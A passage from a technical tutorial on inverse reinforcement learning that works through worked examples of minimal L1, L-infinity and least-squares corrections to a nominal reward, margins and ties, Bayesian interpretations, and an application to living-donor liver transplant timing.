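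The tempting action is worth 0.5·4 = 2 at each start, so there are three gaps of 2. There are ten rewards: three observed actions, three rest states, three tempting actions, and h. The smallest correction treats the three starts alike, or can do so without loss, because averaging a correction over the starts never makes it larger. Let a and b be the rise at each observed action and at each rest state, and let c and e be the fall at each tempting action and at h. The behavior is optimal when

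a + ½·b + c + ½·e ≥ 2.

Under L1 the total change is 3a + 3b + 3c + e, because a, b and c each apply to three rewards and e applies to one. Raising the rewards of the observed actions by 2 each closes the gaps with a total change of 6, and so does lowering the rewards of the tempting actions by 2 each. Lowering h by 4 also closes all three gaps, with a total change of 4. Lowering h by a smaller amount e leaves 2 − e/2 of each gap to close by changing other rewards. The total is then e + 3·(2 − e/2) = 6 − e/2, which falls as e increases to 4. So the L1 correction lowers h from 4 to 0 and changes nothing else.

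Under L-infinity, all ten rewards can change by the same θ, and the condition becomes 3θ ≥ 2. The rewards for each observed action and each rest state rise by 2/3, and those for each tempting action and h fall by 2/3.

Least squares minimizes 3a² + 3b² + 3c² + e². With λ as the Lagrange multiplier for each start, a = c = λ and b = λ/2. All three gaps depend on h, so e = 3λ/2. The condition becomes 3λ = 2, so λ = 2/3. The observed actions rise by 2/3, the tempting actions fall by 2/3, the rest states rise by 1/3, and h falls by 1.

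| | Nominal | L1 | L-infinity | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each observed action | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Each rest state | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Each tempting action | 0 | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| State h | 4 | 0 | 10/3 | 3 |
| Corrected value of each start | | 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Total change | | 4 | 6.67 | 6 |
| Largest change | | 4 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Root of the sum of squares | | 4 | 2.11 | 2 |

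For the dual check, let the agent switch z visits to the tempting action at each start. This removes z visits from each observed action and z/2 from each rest state, and adds z to each tempting action and 3z/2 to h. The nominal gain is 6z.

- For L1, no pair may change by more than one visit. The visits to h reach this limit first, at z = 2/3, and the gain is 4. Every other pair is strictly inside its limits at that point, so no optimal L1 correction changes any reward but that of h.
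- For L-infinity, the absolute changes add up to 9z, and 6z/9z = 2/3. The deviation touches all ten pairs, so the L-infinity correction is unique as well.
- For least squares with z = 1, the squares of the changes add up to 3·(1 + ¼ + 1) + 9/4 = 9. The size of the deviation is 3 and the ratio is 6/3 = 2.

Raising the reward of each observed action by its shortfall is L1-optimal for the two paths. In this example, the same method changes the rewards by a total of 6 instead of the minimum of 4, because visits from the three starts accumulate at h, as visits from the ten houses did at the cabin.

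### How the answer changes with the number of starts

With n starts instead of three, raising the rewards of the observed actions requires a total change of 2n, while lowering the reward at h still requires a change of 4. The L1 correction therefore raises the observed actions' rewards when n < 2 and lowers the reward at h when n > 2. At n = 2 the two corrections have the same total change, as does any mixture of them. The least-squares correction shifts gradually as n grows, changing the reward at h by 4n/(9 + n) and the reward of each observed action by 8/(9 + n). The L-infinity correction changes every reward by 2/3 for all n.

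| Starts | L1 | Least squares: fall at h | Least squares: rise at each observed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 at the start's own choice | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4, split in any way between h and the choices | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 4 at h | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 4 at h | 2.11 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 4 at h | 3.67 | 0.07 |

For a general discount factor γ, the L1 correction changes the reward at h when nγ > 1. Discounting makes a change at h less effective at each start, but that one change affects all n starts.

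Whether the jump is an advantage depends on what kind of error the analyst expects in the nominal reward. If h's 4 is a single estimate, one wrong entry explains all three refusals, which is more plausible than the agent having a separate liking for each of three unrelated actions. If the agent's habits formed separately at each start, the agent may like h well enough. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, describe the norm in an estimation problem as a measure of implausibility, so the smallest solution is the most plausible. Under this reading, L1 corresponds to independent errors with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, and least squares corresponds to independent errors with a normal distribution. L-infinity suits errors that are uniform within a common unknown bound, because the smallest bound that fits makes the data most likely.

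The same pattern appears in data fitting. The lecture notes *Data fitting, approximation, and estimation* compare the errors from fitting the same data under L1, L-infinity and least squares. L1 leaves the most errors at or near zero but also the widest spread, L-infinity leaves the narrowest range, and least squares lies between them. In the shared temptation example, L1 leaves nine rewards unchanged and changes the tenth by 4, six times the largest change under L-infinity.

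Zhang and colleagues object to L1 for this reason in the pricing problem. Minimizing the total cost of repricing can drastically change the prices of a few links, which may force the provider to renegotiate contracts or break service agreements. They argue that the provider cares about the worst-affected link and should use L-infinity. They add that L-infinity need not make the changes equal. It does in both examples here only because the alternative involves every reward.

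The argument is weaker in estimation than in design, because no contract depends on the analyst's estimate for h. The L-infinity correction gives no indication of where the error is, because it changes all ten estimates by the same amount.

One could also minimize the number of changed rewards. The L1 correction does this in both examples, where it changes one reward, but it does not do so in general. With two starts and γ = 0.4, each gap is 1.6, so raising the rewards of the two observed actions takes a total change of 3.2, while changing h alone takes 4. The L1 correction therefore changes two rewards, although changing one would be enough. Minimizing the number of changes is also much harder computationally. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that the inverse shortest path problem is NP-hard when the objective counts changed links.

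### Freezing the unvisited pairs

In the shared temptation example, the L1 correction changes only the reward at h, a state the agent has never visited. All six pairs in the agent's record keep their nominal rewards. Under the corrected rewards, the agent would get nothing from h, and the evidence for this is that the agent declined to go there three times.

An analyst may want a correction to change only the rewards of observed pairs. Freezing the rewards of all other pairs is the limit of the weighted problem as the weights on those pairs go to infinity. In the dual, this removes each frozen pair's bound under L1 and its term in the sum under L-infinity, so visits to frozen pairs no longer count toward the size of a deviation. A solution still exists, because the correction can raise the reward of each observed action by its shortfall.

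With the rewards of the tempting actions and h held fixed, the condition at each start is a + ½·b ≥ 2. The L1 solution now changes only the observed actions, since a unit of change at a rest state closes only half as much of the gap. Each observed action's reward rises by 2, for a total of 6. Under L-infinity, a = b = θ gives 1.5θ = 2, so the bound is 4/3, twice its earlier value. Least squares has a = λ and b = λ/2, so λ = 8/5.

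| | Nominal | L1 | L-infinity | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each observed action | 0 | 2 | 4/3 | 8/5 |
| Each rest state | 0 | 0 | 4/3 | 4/5 |
| Each tempting action (frozen) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State h (frozen) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Size in the norm used | | 6 | 4/3 | 3.10 |
| Size without freezing | | 4 | 2/3 | 2 |

The dual deviations give the same values. Under L1, each start can now give up a full visit, because nothing limits the visits to h, so the gain is 3·2 = 6. Under L-infinity, only the 1.5 visits that leave the observed action and its rest state count, so the ratio is 2/1.5 = 4/3. Under least squares, if three starts each give up one visit, the gain is 6 and the deviation has size √(3·1.25), about 1.94, so the ratio is about 3.10.

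Freezing has a smaller effect on the two paths. The L1 total stays at 3.5, since raising the observed first step was already one of the optimal corrections, and freezing only removes the choice of split. The L-infinity bound doubles from 1 to 2, so every step of the observed path has a reward of 2, the same as on the path the agent did not take. The increase in the L1 total from freezing therefore comes from sharing. With 100 starts, the total is 200 with freezing and 4 without it.

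Freezing also biases the correction. It treats the nominal reward as exact at the pairs where no behavior has tested it, so the correction has to raise the rewards of actions the agent takes. Putting a weight on h is a compromise. If the weight is below 1.5, the L1 correction still lowers h by 4. Above 1.5, it leaves h alone and changes the rewards of the choices at the three starts, for a total change of 6. The analyst then only has to judge whether the estimate for h is more than 1.5 times as trustworthy as the others, which is easier than judging whether it is exact.

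Further observation could decide between the two L1 corrections. Suppose the agent reaches a fourth start, where it can stop and receive 0 or take an action that pays 0 and leads to h. If h is worth 0 to the agent, as in the unfrozen correction, it has no reason to go. If h still pays 4 and the agent avoided it before because it liked the three observed actions, it will go, since going is worth 2 and stopping is worth 0.

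## Ties, flat rewards and the need for a margin

In both examples, the observed behavior and the alternative the agent declined earn exactly the same under every corrected reward, so a planner (any procedure that computes an optimal policy) could return either one. Whenever the observed behavior is not optimal under the nominal reward, any smallest correction that makes it optimal leaves some other policy earning exactly as much.

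### Why the nearest reward ties

Suppose the observed behavior had a strict lead over every other deterministic policy under the corrected reward r0 + D. There are finitely many such policies, so the smallest lead is positive. Shrinking the correction slightly, to (1−t)·D for some small t > 0, would then preserve a lead over all of them, so D was not the smallest correction that fits.

The rewards that make the given behavior optimal form a cone, and r0 lies outside it, so the nearest reward in the cone is on its boundary. Ahmadian and colleagues remark that in the interior of such a cone the given solutions are the only optimal ones. The nearest reward always has ties, because the correction stops as soon as the behavior becomes optimal. Ties are rare among random rewards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that a reward drawn from a continuous distribution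 has a single optimal pattern of visits with probability one.

Under either norm, the smallest correction exactly cancels the gain of the critical alternative (the policy with the largest ratio of nominal gain to size), so that policy ties with the target policy. In the two-town example, the L-infinity correction has to make the first town's two roads equally good.

In the one-shot choice with rewards 0, 5, 4 and 1, the L-infinity correction with the smallest entries leaves three options tied at 2.5. A planner that picks at random among the best options chooses the agent's option one time in three. The probability of recovering the agent's policy falls further when several states have ties. The L1 correction for the ten houses makes staying and moving equally good in every house, so a planner that breaks each tie with a coin flip returns the observed policy one time in 1,024.

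Ties matter more when someone uses the correction to steer behavior. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) study a leader who adds rewards to certain states, within a budget, so that a follower will go where the leader wants. The usual formulation assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. They give examples in which the leader's payoff depends on that assumption. They also point out that a small error in the leader's knowledge of the follower's rewards can substantially reduce that payoff, because the follower's best response changes abruptly as the rewards change.

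### Flat rewards put a cap on every correction

Some rewards make every policy tie. Take any value vector V and set

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ·Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′) at every pair.

A reward is flat if it has the form R(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s,a] for some function V of the state. Flat rewards are potential shapings of the zero reward, with potential F = −V, so every policy has the same expected return from a given state. A constant reward c is the case in which V equals c/(1−γ) in every state. Since any behavior is optimal under a flat reward, the smallest correction is at most the distance from the nominal reward to the nearest flat one.

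We can compute this cap with the linear programs already given by treating every pair as observed. The corrected reward must then satisfy the equality at every pair, which is the definition of a flat reward. The cap depends on the nominal reward and the process but not on the behavior. The earlier bound for the L-infinity norm, half the range of the nominal reward, is the distance to the nearest constant reward, but another flat reward may be nearer. In the tent and lodge example, the nearest constant reward is 0.5 away and the nearest flat reward is 0.45 away.

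In the one-shot choice, the L-infinity cap is 2.5, reached by setting all four options to 2.5. The smallest correction for the agent that picks the option at 0 is also 2.5, so replacing the nominal reward with a constant is no larger a change. Under L1 the cap is 8 and the correction is 5, so the smallest correction stays closer to the nominal reward than any constant reward does. In the house and cabin example, with work at 3, the L-infinity cap is 1.5 and the correction is 0.85.

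An analyst should report the cap next to the correction, because a corrected reward whose distance from the nominal reward is close to the cap may keep little of it. For example, the L-infinity correction for the two paths gives every step a reward of 1. Such a reward is consistent with what the agent did, but it would also be consistent with the opposite behavior.

Fixing the scale of the reward does not exclude flat rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* requires the rewards to be nonnegative and sum to one, and its example of a degenerate solution is the reward that assigns every pair the same value. A linear program that imposes only the fitting constraints may return that reward, depending on its objective or how the solver breaks ties.

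### Adding a margin

A small further change to the reward removes the ties. If the observed policy is deterministic and optimal under the corrected reward, lowering the reward of every other action in the visited states by a small δ makes the observed behavior the only optimum. The observed return stays the same, but any policy with a different occupancy measure must take one of those actions at some point, so its return falls. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) proves a similar result for long-run average rewards. For processes with a fixed number of steps, *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) constructs a nearby process in which an optimal policy leads every alternative action by at least ε.

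Since δ can be arbitrarily small, there is no smallest correction that makes the behavior uniquely optimal. For any correction that does, a slightly smaller one also works. An analyst who wants the behavior to be strictly better than every alternative has to specify by how much.

A margin m does this. For every unobserved action in a visited state, the condition D(s,a) + g(s,a) ≤ 0 becomes

D(s,a) + g(s,a) ≤ −m.

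Requiring a margin of m is equivalent to raising the nominal reward of each unobserved action by m in the original problem, so the same linear programs solve it. With the margin, taking an unobserved action once lowers the agent's long-run value by at least m. A planner whose estimate of each action's value is off by less than m/2 will still choose the observed action.

With a margin of m = 1, the chosen option in the one-shot choice must have reward V and every other option a reward of at most V − 1. The L1 norm of the minimal correction rises from 5 to 6, and the L-infinity norm from 2.5 to 3.

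| Option | Nominal | L1, V = 5 | L1, V = 6 | L-infinity, V = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Top | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Last | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Size in the norm used | | 6 | 6 | 3 |

With unit weights and a process that never ends, a margin of m adds at most m/2 to the L-infinity size. This follows from starting with the old correction and applying the shift that gave the bound of half the largest advantage, with m in place of M. Under L1, the margin adds at most m to the total for each unobserved action in a visited state, but it can add much less. In the ten houses, a margin of 1 in every house raises the total only from 1.89 to 2, because cutting the reward for cabin work from 10/9 to 1 lowers the value of moving in all ten houses at once.

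A margin can make a correction necessary even when the agent's choice is already optimal. If the agent picks the option worth 5 and the margin m is 2, that option's lead over the one worth 4 is only 1, so the minimal correction has an L1 norm of 1.

A margin can also protect the fit against later changes to the reward. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023) studies games in which several players act in the same process. Its algorithm solves a linearly constrained problem with small margins, then adds a random perturbation to the rewards. The margins leave room for this perturbation, and the resulting game meets all the requirements with probability one.

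### Bounds, signs and restricted rewards

A bound on each change limits how far the correction can move any single estimate, but it does not remove ties. If no reward in the one-shot choice may change by more than 3, the L1 total rises from 5 to 6 and the three best options all have a reward of 3, which adds a tie. If the bound is below 2.5, the size of the smallest L-infinity correction, no correction exists.

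A sign restriction protects the nominal reward better. If the correction may only raise the reward of the chosen option, that option rises to 5 and the other three keep their values and ranking. The chosen option then ties with the top one, and only a further increase breaks the tie. A leader with a bonus budget of exactly 5 has nothing left for that increase. Wu and colleagues show that a budget can block the usual remedy of slightly perturbing the leader's solution, and that in some common cases no allocation makes the desired response unique. Their remedy, called an interior-point allocation, exists whenever the leader, under favorable tie-breaking, could reach the best payoff with some budget to spare.

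Restricting the form of the reward can make a margin impossible. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state, and that an agent can stay or switch between two states but always stays where it starts. Staying in the first state is optimal only if its reward is at least as high as the second state's, and staying in the second is optimal only if the reverse holds. The two rewards must be equal, so only a flat reward fits, and it leaves no margin. If rewards could also depend on the action, a reward for staying would explain the behavior with a margin.

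Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort all such problems into three regimes. For each state and each alternative action, they form a vector that lists how much one unit of reward in each state adds to the observed action's lead over that alternative. If the origin is in the interior of the convex hull of these vectors, only the zero reward fits. If it is on the boundary, as for the agent that always stays, nonzero rewards may fit but none gives a strict lead. If it is outside the hull, infinitely many rewards fit and some give a strict lead.

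When the analyst estimates the transition probabilities from data, a small error can move a boundary case into either of the other regimes, and no finite sample is enough to determine which regime holds. Outside the hull, the number of samples needed grows with 1/β², where β is the smallest lead under a reward whose absolute values sum to 1. The analyst's program minimizes Σ|R(s)| subject to a lead of at least 1 everywhere. This is the L1 correction with a margin of 1 and a nominal reward of zero, and without the margin its solution would be zero.

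Analysts often define the reward as a weighted sum θ·φ(s,a) of known features of each state-action pair. If the features cannot distinguish the chosen option from the top one, no change to θ closes the gap of 5. The program in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* uses slack variables to avoid infeasibility. It minimizes half the squared length of θ plus C times the total slack, where the slack measures how far the chosen action's lead over each alternative falls short of a unit margin. Setting θ to zero is always feasible and incurs a penalty of C per alternative action, so a small C pushes the solution toward the zero reward that the margin was meant to exclude.

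### Unique optima in whole numbers

Another way to define a strict lead is to require whole-number costs. Ahmadian and colleagues require both whole-number costs and a unique optimum in their routing problem. They explain that uniqueness avoids "spurious solutions" and that integrality makes the set of allowed costs closed, so that a smallest one exists. For the one-shot choice, a strict lead in whole numbers is a lead of at least 1, and the corrections have the same sizes as with m = 1. The unit of measurement sets the margin, so if costs were whole numbers of tenths, the lead would only have to be 0.1.

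When several routes are prescribed, their requirement can be met only if the prescribed set includes every route that can be assembled from the links of those routes, because all of these are shortest whenever the prescribed routes are. Similarly, if an agent mixes actions in several states, every combination of its observed actions ties, so the strongest possible requirement is that no other action is optimal. For a single origin and destination, their method also finds the whole-number costs closest to a given starting vector under the L-infinity norm.

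Whole-number rewards do not guarantee a useful margin in a Markov decision process. At γ = 0.5, two 21-step paths whose rewards differ only at the last step, by 1, differ in value by about one millionth. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) finds a similar problem in general integer programs, where the margin it can guarantee is positive but exponentially small in the number of dimensions.

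### Maximizing the lead instead

A margin asks for a fixed lead at the least change. The rule that Ng and Russell proposed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* asks for the largest lead and penalizes large rewards. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write it as a program that standard software can solve:

maximize Σₛ (lead of the observed action over the best alternative in s) − λ·Σₛ |r(s)|

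subject to the observed policy being optimal in every state, and |r(s)| ≤ r_max.

The bound r_max is necessary because doubling a reward doubles every lead. Zhu and colleagues show that it affects only the size of the rewards, not which are nonzero, so any positive number works. The penalty λ matters more. Above a critical value of λ, the best solution is the zero reward, so they suggest searching for a λ just below that value to get the simplest nonzero reward.

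For the one-shot choice, with a reward for each option and r_max = 100, the rule's answer depends on λ. If λ is below 1/3, the chosen option gets 100 and the others get −100. If λ is between 1/3 and 1, the chosen option gets 100 and the others get 0. If λ is above 1, every option gets 0. In each case, the options with nominal rewards 5, 4 and 1 all receive the same reward, because the rule does not use the nominal rewards.

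Zhu and colleagues tested their program on a 16-by-16 grid where the agent moves in a random direction 10 percent of the time. In 1.65 seconds, the program recovered a reward with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one. The optimal policy under the recovered reward matched the observed action in 94 percent of the cells. Since the constraints make the observed policy optimal, the roughly 15 mismatches must come from ties or rounding errors. The rule allows ties because it maximizes the sum of the leads, and a lead of zero in one cell may permit larger leads elsewhere.

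They also considered an agent chasing a reward that moves each time the agent collects it. No fixed reward explains the whole record, so the original program tends to return zero. They split the record each time the reward moved and required optimality only within the states visited in each part. This recovered all the reward locations but relied on knowing when to split.

### What a nominal reward adds

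A nominal reward gives the correction a unit. The planners' estimates are in minutes, so the commuter's lead of 1 minute has a definite size. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that the size of the margin is arbitrary in maximum-margin methods without a nominal reward, because one can rescale it together with the reward. A nominal reward also removes the need for r_max and λ, and it lets us select one reward from each family of shaped versions, the one nearest to the nominal reward.

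Some methods instead use a convention to choose among rewards that fit equally well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) assumes that the agent chooses better actions with higher probability. A flat reward then predicts random behavior, so it no longer fits every possible behavior. Shaping still doesn't change the fit, so the method uses a normalization to pick one reward from each family of rewards that differ only by shaping.

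A nominal reward does not determine how large the margin should be, and the smallest correction to it can still be flat. Its scale is also an assumption that we cannot test by observing behavior. Because the rewards that fit the behavior form a cone, doubling every nominal reward doubles the smallest correction. If the planners' figures for both roads were twice the true ones, they would conclude that the commuter values the coast road 10 minutes more than they thought, instead of 5, even though she would take the same road every morning.

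## Reading a correction as a change in estimated values

When the planners conclude that the commuter values the coast road 5 minutes more than they thought, they are describing her preferences. The values V(s) in the linear program are forecasts of her expected reward from state s onward. An analyst who confuses the two may report a change in her preferences when only a forecast has changed.

### Two meanings of value

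V(s) is a forecast of the discounted reward that the agent can collect from state s onward, so it depends on the rewards, the discount factor and where each action leads. If the city opened a 10-minute tunnel, the value of a morning at home would rise from −200 to −100, but the commuter would feel the same about driving and the sea. The reward should record those feelings, so it should stay the same when the roads change. Neither the reward nor the value measures whether a preference is good, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* lists among the limits of the method that inferred intent need not match ethically acceptable goals.

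This example shows how a change in one reward changes several values. A hiker at a car park can sit in a café, for a reward of 2, or climb a mountain in three stages: a first slope with reward −1, a second slope with reward −2 and the summit with reward 4. With γ = 0.5, the climb is worth −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which is less than the café, but the hiker climbs. The analyst has good figures for the slopes and the café, so they get weight 5, but has only guessed the summit reward, so it gets weight 1.

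The gap is 3. Closing it at the first slope or the café takes a reward change of 3, which is a weighted change of 15 at weight 5. At the second slope it takes a change of 6, or 30 when weighted. At the summit it takes a change of 12, which is still 12 when weighted. This is the smallest weighted change, so the L1 correction raises the summit's reward from 4 to 16.

| State | Value of climbing on, nominal | Value of climbing on, corrected | Residual of climbing on | Change in reward |
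|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 4 | 16 | −12 | +12 |
| Foot of the second slope | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Car park | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The correction cancels the residual at each observed pair. At the summit, the nominal reward is 12 below the state's new value and no reward follows, so the reward has to rise by 12. At the second slope, the nominal reward plus half the summit's new value is −2 + 8 = 6, which is the slope's new value, so the residual is zero and the reward stays the same. The same happens at the car park, where −1 + 3 = 2.

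Three values have therefore risen, by 12, 6 and 3, because the analyst changed one estimate of what the hiker likes. Treating these increases as separate findings would count the summit three times. In general, the value of following the observed policy from a state changes by the expected discounted sum of the corrections the agent will meet from there on, with a correction k steps ahead weighted by γᵏ.

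A value can also stay the same when the explanation for it changes. Before the correction, the most the hiker could earn from the car park was 2, at the café, and it is still 2 afterwards.

### What makes a correction a belief update

Chan and colleagues interpret the nominal parameter as "an a priori belief or estimate". If it is one, Bayes' rule says how the behavior should change it:

probability of r given the behavior ∝ prior probability of r × probability of the behavior given r.

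Suppose that the person always acts optimally and that the analyst knows the transition probabilities. The last factor is then 0 for every reward that does not fit the behavior, and 1 for every reward under which the behavior is the only optimum. The posterior is therefore the prior restricted to the rewards that fit, scaled up. If the prior density falls as the norm of D = r − r0 grows, the most probable remaining reward is the one with the smallest correction.

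Ties complicate this slightly, because the smallest correction always lies where another policy earns as much. If the person breaks ties at random, the likelihood at that point is below 1, and rewards just inside the fitting set are more probable. The smallest correction is then the limit that increasingly probable rewards approach. Under a continuous prior, the set of tied rewards has probability zero, so the rest of the posterior is unaffected.

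Three prior densities correspond to the three norms, where m is the number of rewards and b and σ set the expected size of the errors:

- L1: exp(−Σₛₐ w(s,a)·|D(s,a)| / b)
- least squares: exp(−Σₛₐ D(s,a)² / 2σ²)
- L-infinity: exp(−maxₛₐ w(s,a)·|D(s,a)| / b)

The first two are the Laplace and normal priors associated with these norms, with independent errors. Under the third, the errors are dependent. One can generate them by drawing a common bound θ from a gamma distribution with density proportional to θᵐ·exp(−θ/b), and then drawing each error uniformly between −θ/w(s,a) and θ/w(s,a). To check this, let M be the largest weighted error. The uniform densities contribute a factor proportional to θ⁻ᵐ, which cancels θᵐ, and θ must be at least M. Integrating exp(−θ/b) from M upward gives b·exp(−M/b), which is the density above up to a constant. An analyst with this prior who learns that one estimate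 is badly off should therefore expect large errors elsewhere too.

With b = σ = 1 and unit weights, one error of 4 and four errors of 1 have the same density under the Laplace prior. The four small errors have e⁶ (about 400) times the density of the single large one under the normal prior, and e³ (about 20) times under the L-infinity prior. Under the L-infinity prior, adding nine more errors of up to 4 to the single error of 4 would not lower the density. So L1 suits an analyst who thinks a few estimates may be very wrong, least squares suits one who expects many small errors, and L-infinity suits one who thinks that whatever distorted one estimate distorted the others about as much.

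A correction can't be read as a change in estimated values if the nominal reward r0 isn't a belief formed before the behavior was observed. An analyst who has already tuned r0 to that behavior counts the evidence twice. This reading also fails if the analyst chose unit weights because they were the default, since each weight should reflect how much the analyst trusts the corresponding entry of r0.

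### What a single reward leaves out

The most probable reward is not a typical one, because it makes the smallest correction that fits the observed choice, and the planners should expect the true correction to be larger. Suppose their errors for the two roads are independent and follow a Laplace distribution with an average size of b minutes. The commuter's choice shows that the coast road is at least 5 minutes better, relative to the motorway, than they thought. The smallest correction is therefore 5 minutes, but she would make the same choice if the true figure were 8 or 20. The average of all the corrections that fit her choice, weighted by their probability, is b·(x² + 3x + 3)/(x + 2), where x = 5/b. For b = 5, this is 11.7 minutes. If the errors are instead normal with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the average is 9.2 minutes.

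In the shared-temptation example, where an agent at three different starts passes up a state h with nominal reward 4, the L1 correction lowers h to 0 and changes nothing else. Under the matching Laplace prior with b = 1 on all ten rewards, if h is lower than its nominal reward by f, the errors at each start have to cover the remaining 2 − f/2, independently of the other starts. The corrected value of 0 is the peak of the resulting distribution for h, which is wide. Numerical integration over f gives an average of about 1.5 for h and a probability of about 54 percent that h is below 2.

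The L1 correction leaves nine rewards unchanged, but this is not evidence that their estimates were right. It means only that changing them would not raise the density. Under a Laplace prior, an error of exactly zero has probability zero, both before and after the behavior is observed.

Which single reward to report depends on its use. Someone acting on the person's behalf should plan with the average reward, because the return Σₛₐ d(s,a)·r(s,a) is linear in r, so a policy's return averaged over the possible rewards equals its return under the average reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use this idea in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* to carry behavior over to new environments. They note that rewards which explain the same behavior can lead to different policies elsewhere. They consider it too optimistic to pick any fitting reward,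 and they argue that guarding against the worst one can be too cautious. They average over a bounded part of the fitting set and derive a formula for its center.

Lazzati and Metelli also show that a prior that looks neutral can be biased. Under a uniform distribution over all rewards between −1 and 1, some policies are optimal for a larger share of the rewards than others, so the analyst has in effect assumed that certain behavior is more likely. They build priors that make all deterministic policies equally likely. A prior centered on a nominal reward r0 favors certain behavior on purpose, since the analyst expects the person to roughly follow an optimal policy for r0.

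### What the correction depends on

**Shaping the nominal reward leaves the correction unchanged.** Let r0′ be the nominal reward r0 after potential shaping with some function F of the state. For any correction D, r0′ + D is r0 + D with the same shaping, so the two have the same optimal behavior. D therefore fits the behavior when added to r0′ if and only if it does when added to r0. The size of a correction depends on D alone, so for any norm and weights, r0′ and r0 have the same smallest corrections. The residuals are also the same if V − F replaces V. Since F is arbitrary, two analysts who shape the nominal reward differently can agree on the whole correction and disagree by any amount about the value of a state.

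In the shared temptation example, shaping with F = 4 at h and 0 elsewhere lowers the nominal reward of h from 4 to 0 and raises the reward of each of the three actions that lead to h by 0.5·4 = 2. The L1 correction still lowers the reward of h by 4, now from 0 to −4.

Converting every reward from minutes to hours only rescales the correction, but converting only some of them can change which rewards it affects. Suppose the analyst records the reward of h in units worth half as much as the others, so that the table shows 8. This is the same as giving h a weight of 2, and the L1 correction does not change the reward of h when that weight is above 1.5. Measuring a norm across minutes, money and comfort therefore sets weights, even if the analyst did not choose them deliberately.

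**So does the choice of what carries a reward.** An analyst could attach rewards to states only, or could use one number for the action "go to h" whatever the start, and another for "go to rest". Each choice gives a different reward for h:

| Rewards attach to | h under L1 | h under L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Each state-action pair | 0 | 10/3 |
| States only | 0 | 2 |
| States, plus one shared number per action at the starts | 4 | 10/3 |

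In the last row, raising the shared number for "go to rest" by 2 closes all three gaps and is a smaller change than lowering h by 4. When rewards depend only on states, the L-infinity correction can spread the change over fewer entries, so each must change by 2.

Rewards can also depend on the next state. Changing an action's expected reward by 1 then takes a total change of at least 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely next state, because changing the reward for that state has the most effect per unit. Under L1, an action with an uncertain outcome therefore needs a larger correction. Under L-infinity, the correction stays the same size, because changing the reward for every next state by 1 changes the expected reward by 1.

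### A prediction that separates the norms

A belief about what someone cares about should help predict what they will do in other situations. In the shared-temptation example, all three corrections explain the agent's earlier behavior equally well, but they imply different choices between h and a sure reward of 2. Under the L1 correction, h is worth 0, so the agent takes the sure reward. Under L-infinity h is worth 10/3 and under least squares it is worth 3, so in both cases the agent takes h.

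One answer would decide between the corrected rewards, but it would be much weaker evidence about the priors. An analyst with the Laplace prior above assigns a probability of only about 54 percent to the agent refusing h. If the agent accepts, the L1 correction is wrong about h, but the prior behind it gave acceptance nearly even odds.

The test also shows that two nominal rewards that differ by shaping are interchangeable only while the transitions stay the same. With the shaped nominal reward, the L-infinity correction is the same, but it lowers h from 0 to −2/3. The prediction changes from acceptance to refusal because the agent in the new setting goes to h without taking any of the three actions that now carry h's reward. An analyst making predictions in a new environment therefore relies on the nominal reward having assigned each reward to the right state or action.

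### Why patients accept liver transplants early

The first application of inverse optimization to Markov decision processes concerned when a patient with liver disease and a willing living donor should have a transplant. Alagoz, Maillart and colleagues (2004), in *The Optimal Timing of Living-Donor Liver Transplantation*, modeled this decision as a process whose state is the patient's health. They found that the best policy is typically to wait while health is on one side of a threshold and operate once it is on the other. Doctors measure these patients' health with the MELD score, which is higher for sicker patients.

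Sandikci, Nemati Proon and colleagues (2008), in *Are Living-Donor Liver Transplants Timed to Maximize Life Expectancy?*, compared the decisions of 387 patients with the policy that maximizes life expectancy in the model. About 85 percent had the transplant at a lower MELD score than they would have under that policy. The model predicted a shorter life for about 75 percent, and an average loss of about 1,310 days. They concluded that many patients have their transplants too early, though quality of life might explain part of the gap.

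In *Eliciting Patients' Revealed Preferences*, Erkin, Bailey and colleagues (2010) used the expected number of days of life, unadjusted for quality, as the nominal reward. They assumed that patients maximize quality-adjusted life, in which a day in poor health counts for less than a full day, and looked for constrained changes to the unadjusted days that made the observed decision optimal. This avoids asking patients abstract questions about hypothetical states of health. Erkin (2012), in *Eliciting Patient Preferences and Placing Expedited Organs*, considers such questioning to have significant drawbacks.

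Erkin and colleagues presented results for one patient, who had the transplant earlier than the nominal value of the days would justify. The days after the transplant kept their nominal value, which surprised them. The days before it were worth less than their nominal value, and their worth varied with the patient's health. Erkin and colleagues suggested that the patient may find life with the disease unpleasant, may want to have the decision over with, or both.

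A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much such a result can depend on how the rewards are set up. A patient can have a transplant now and live 3,000 days, or wait 300 days and then live 2,900 more. Waiting gives 200 extra days, but the patient has the transplant now. In this example, a correction may only lower rewards, as a quality adjustment would.

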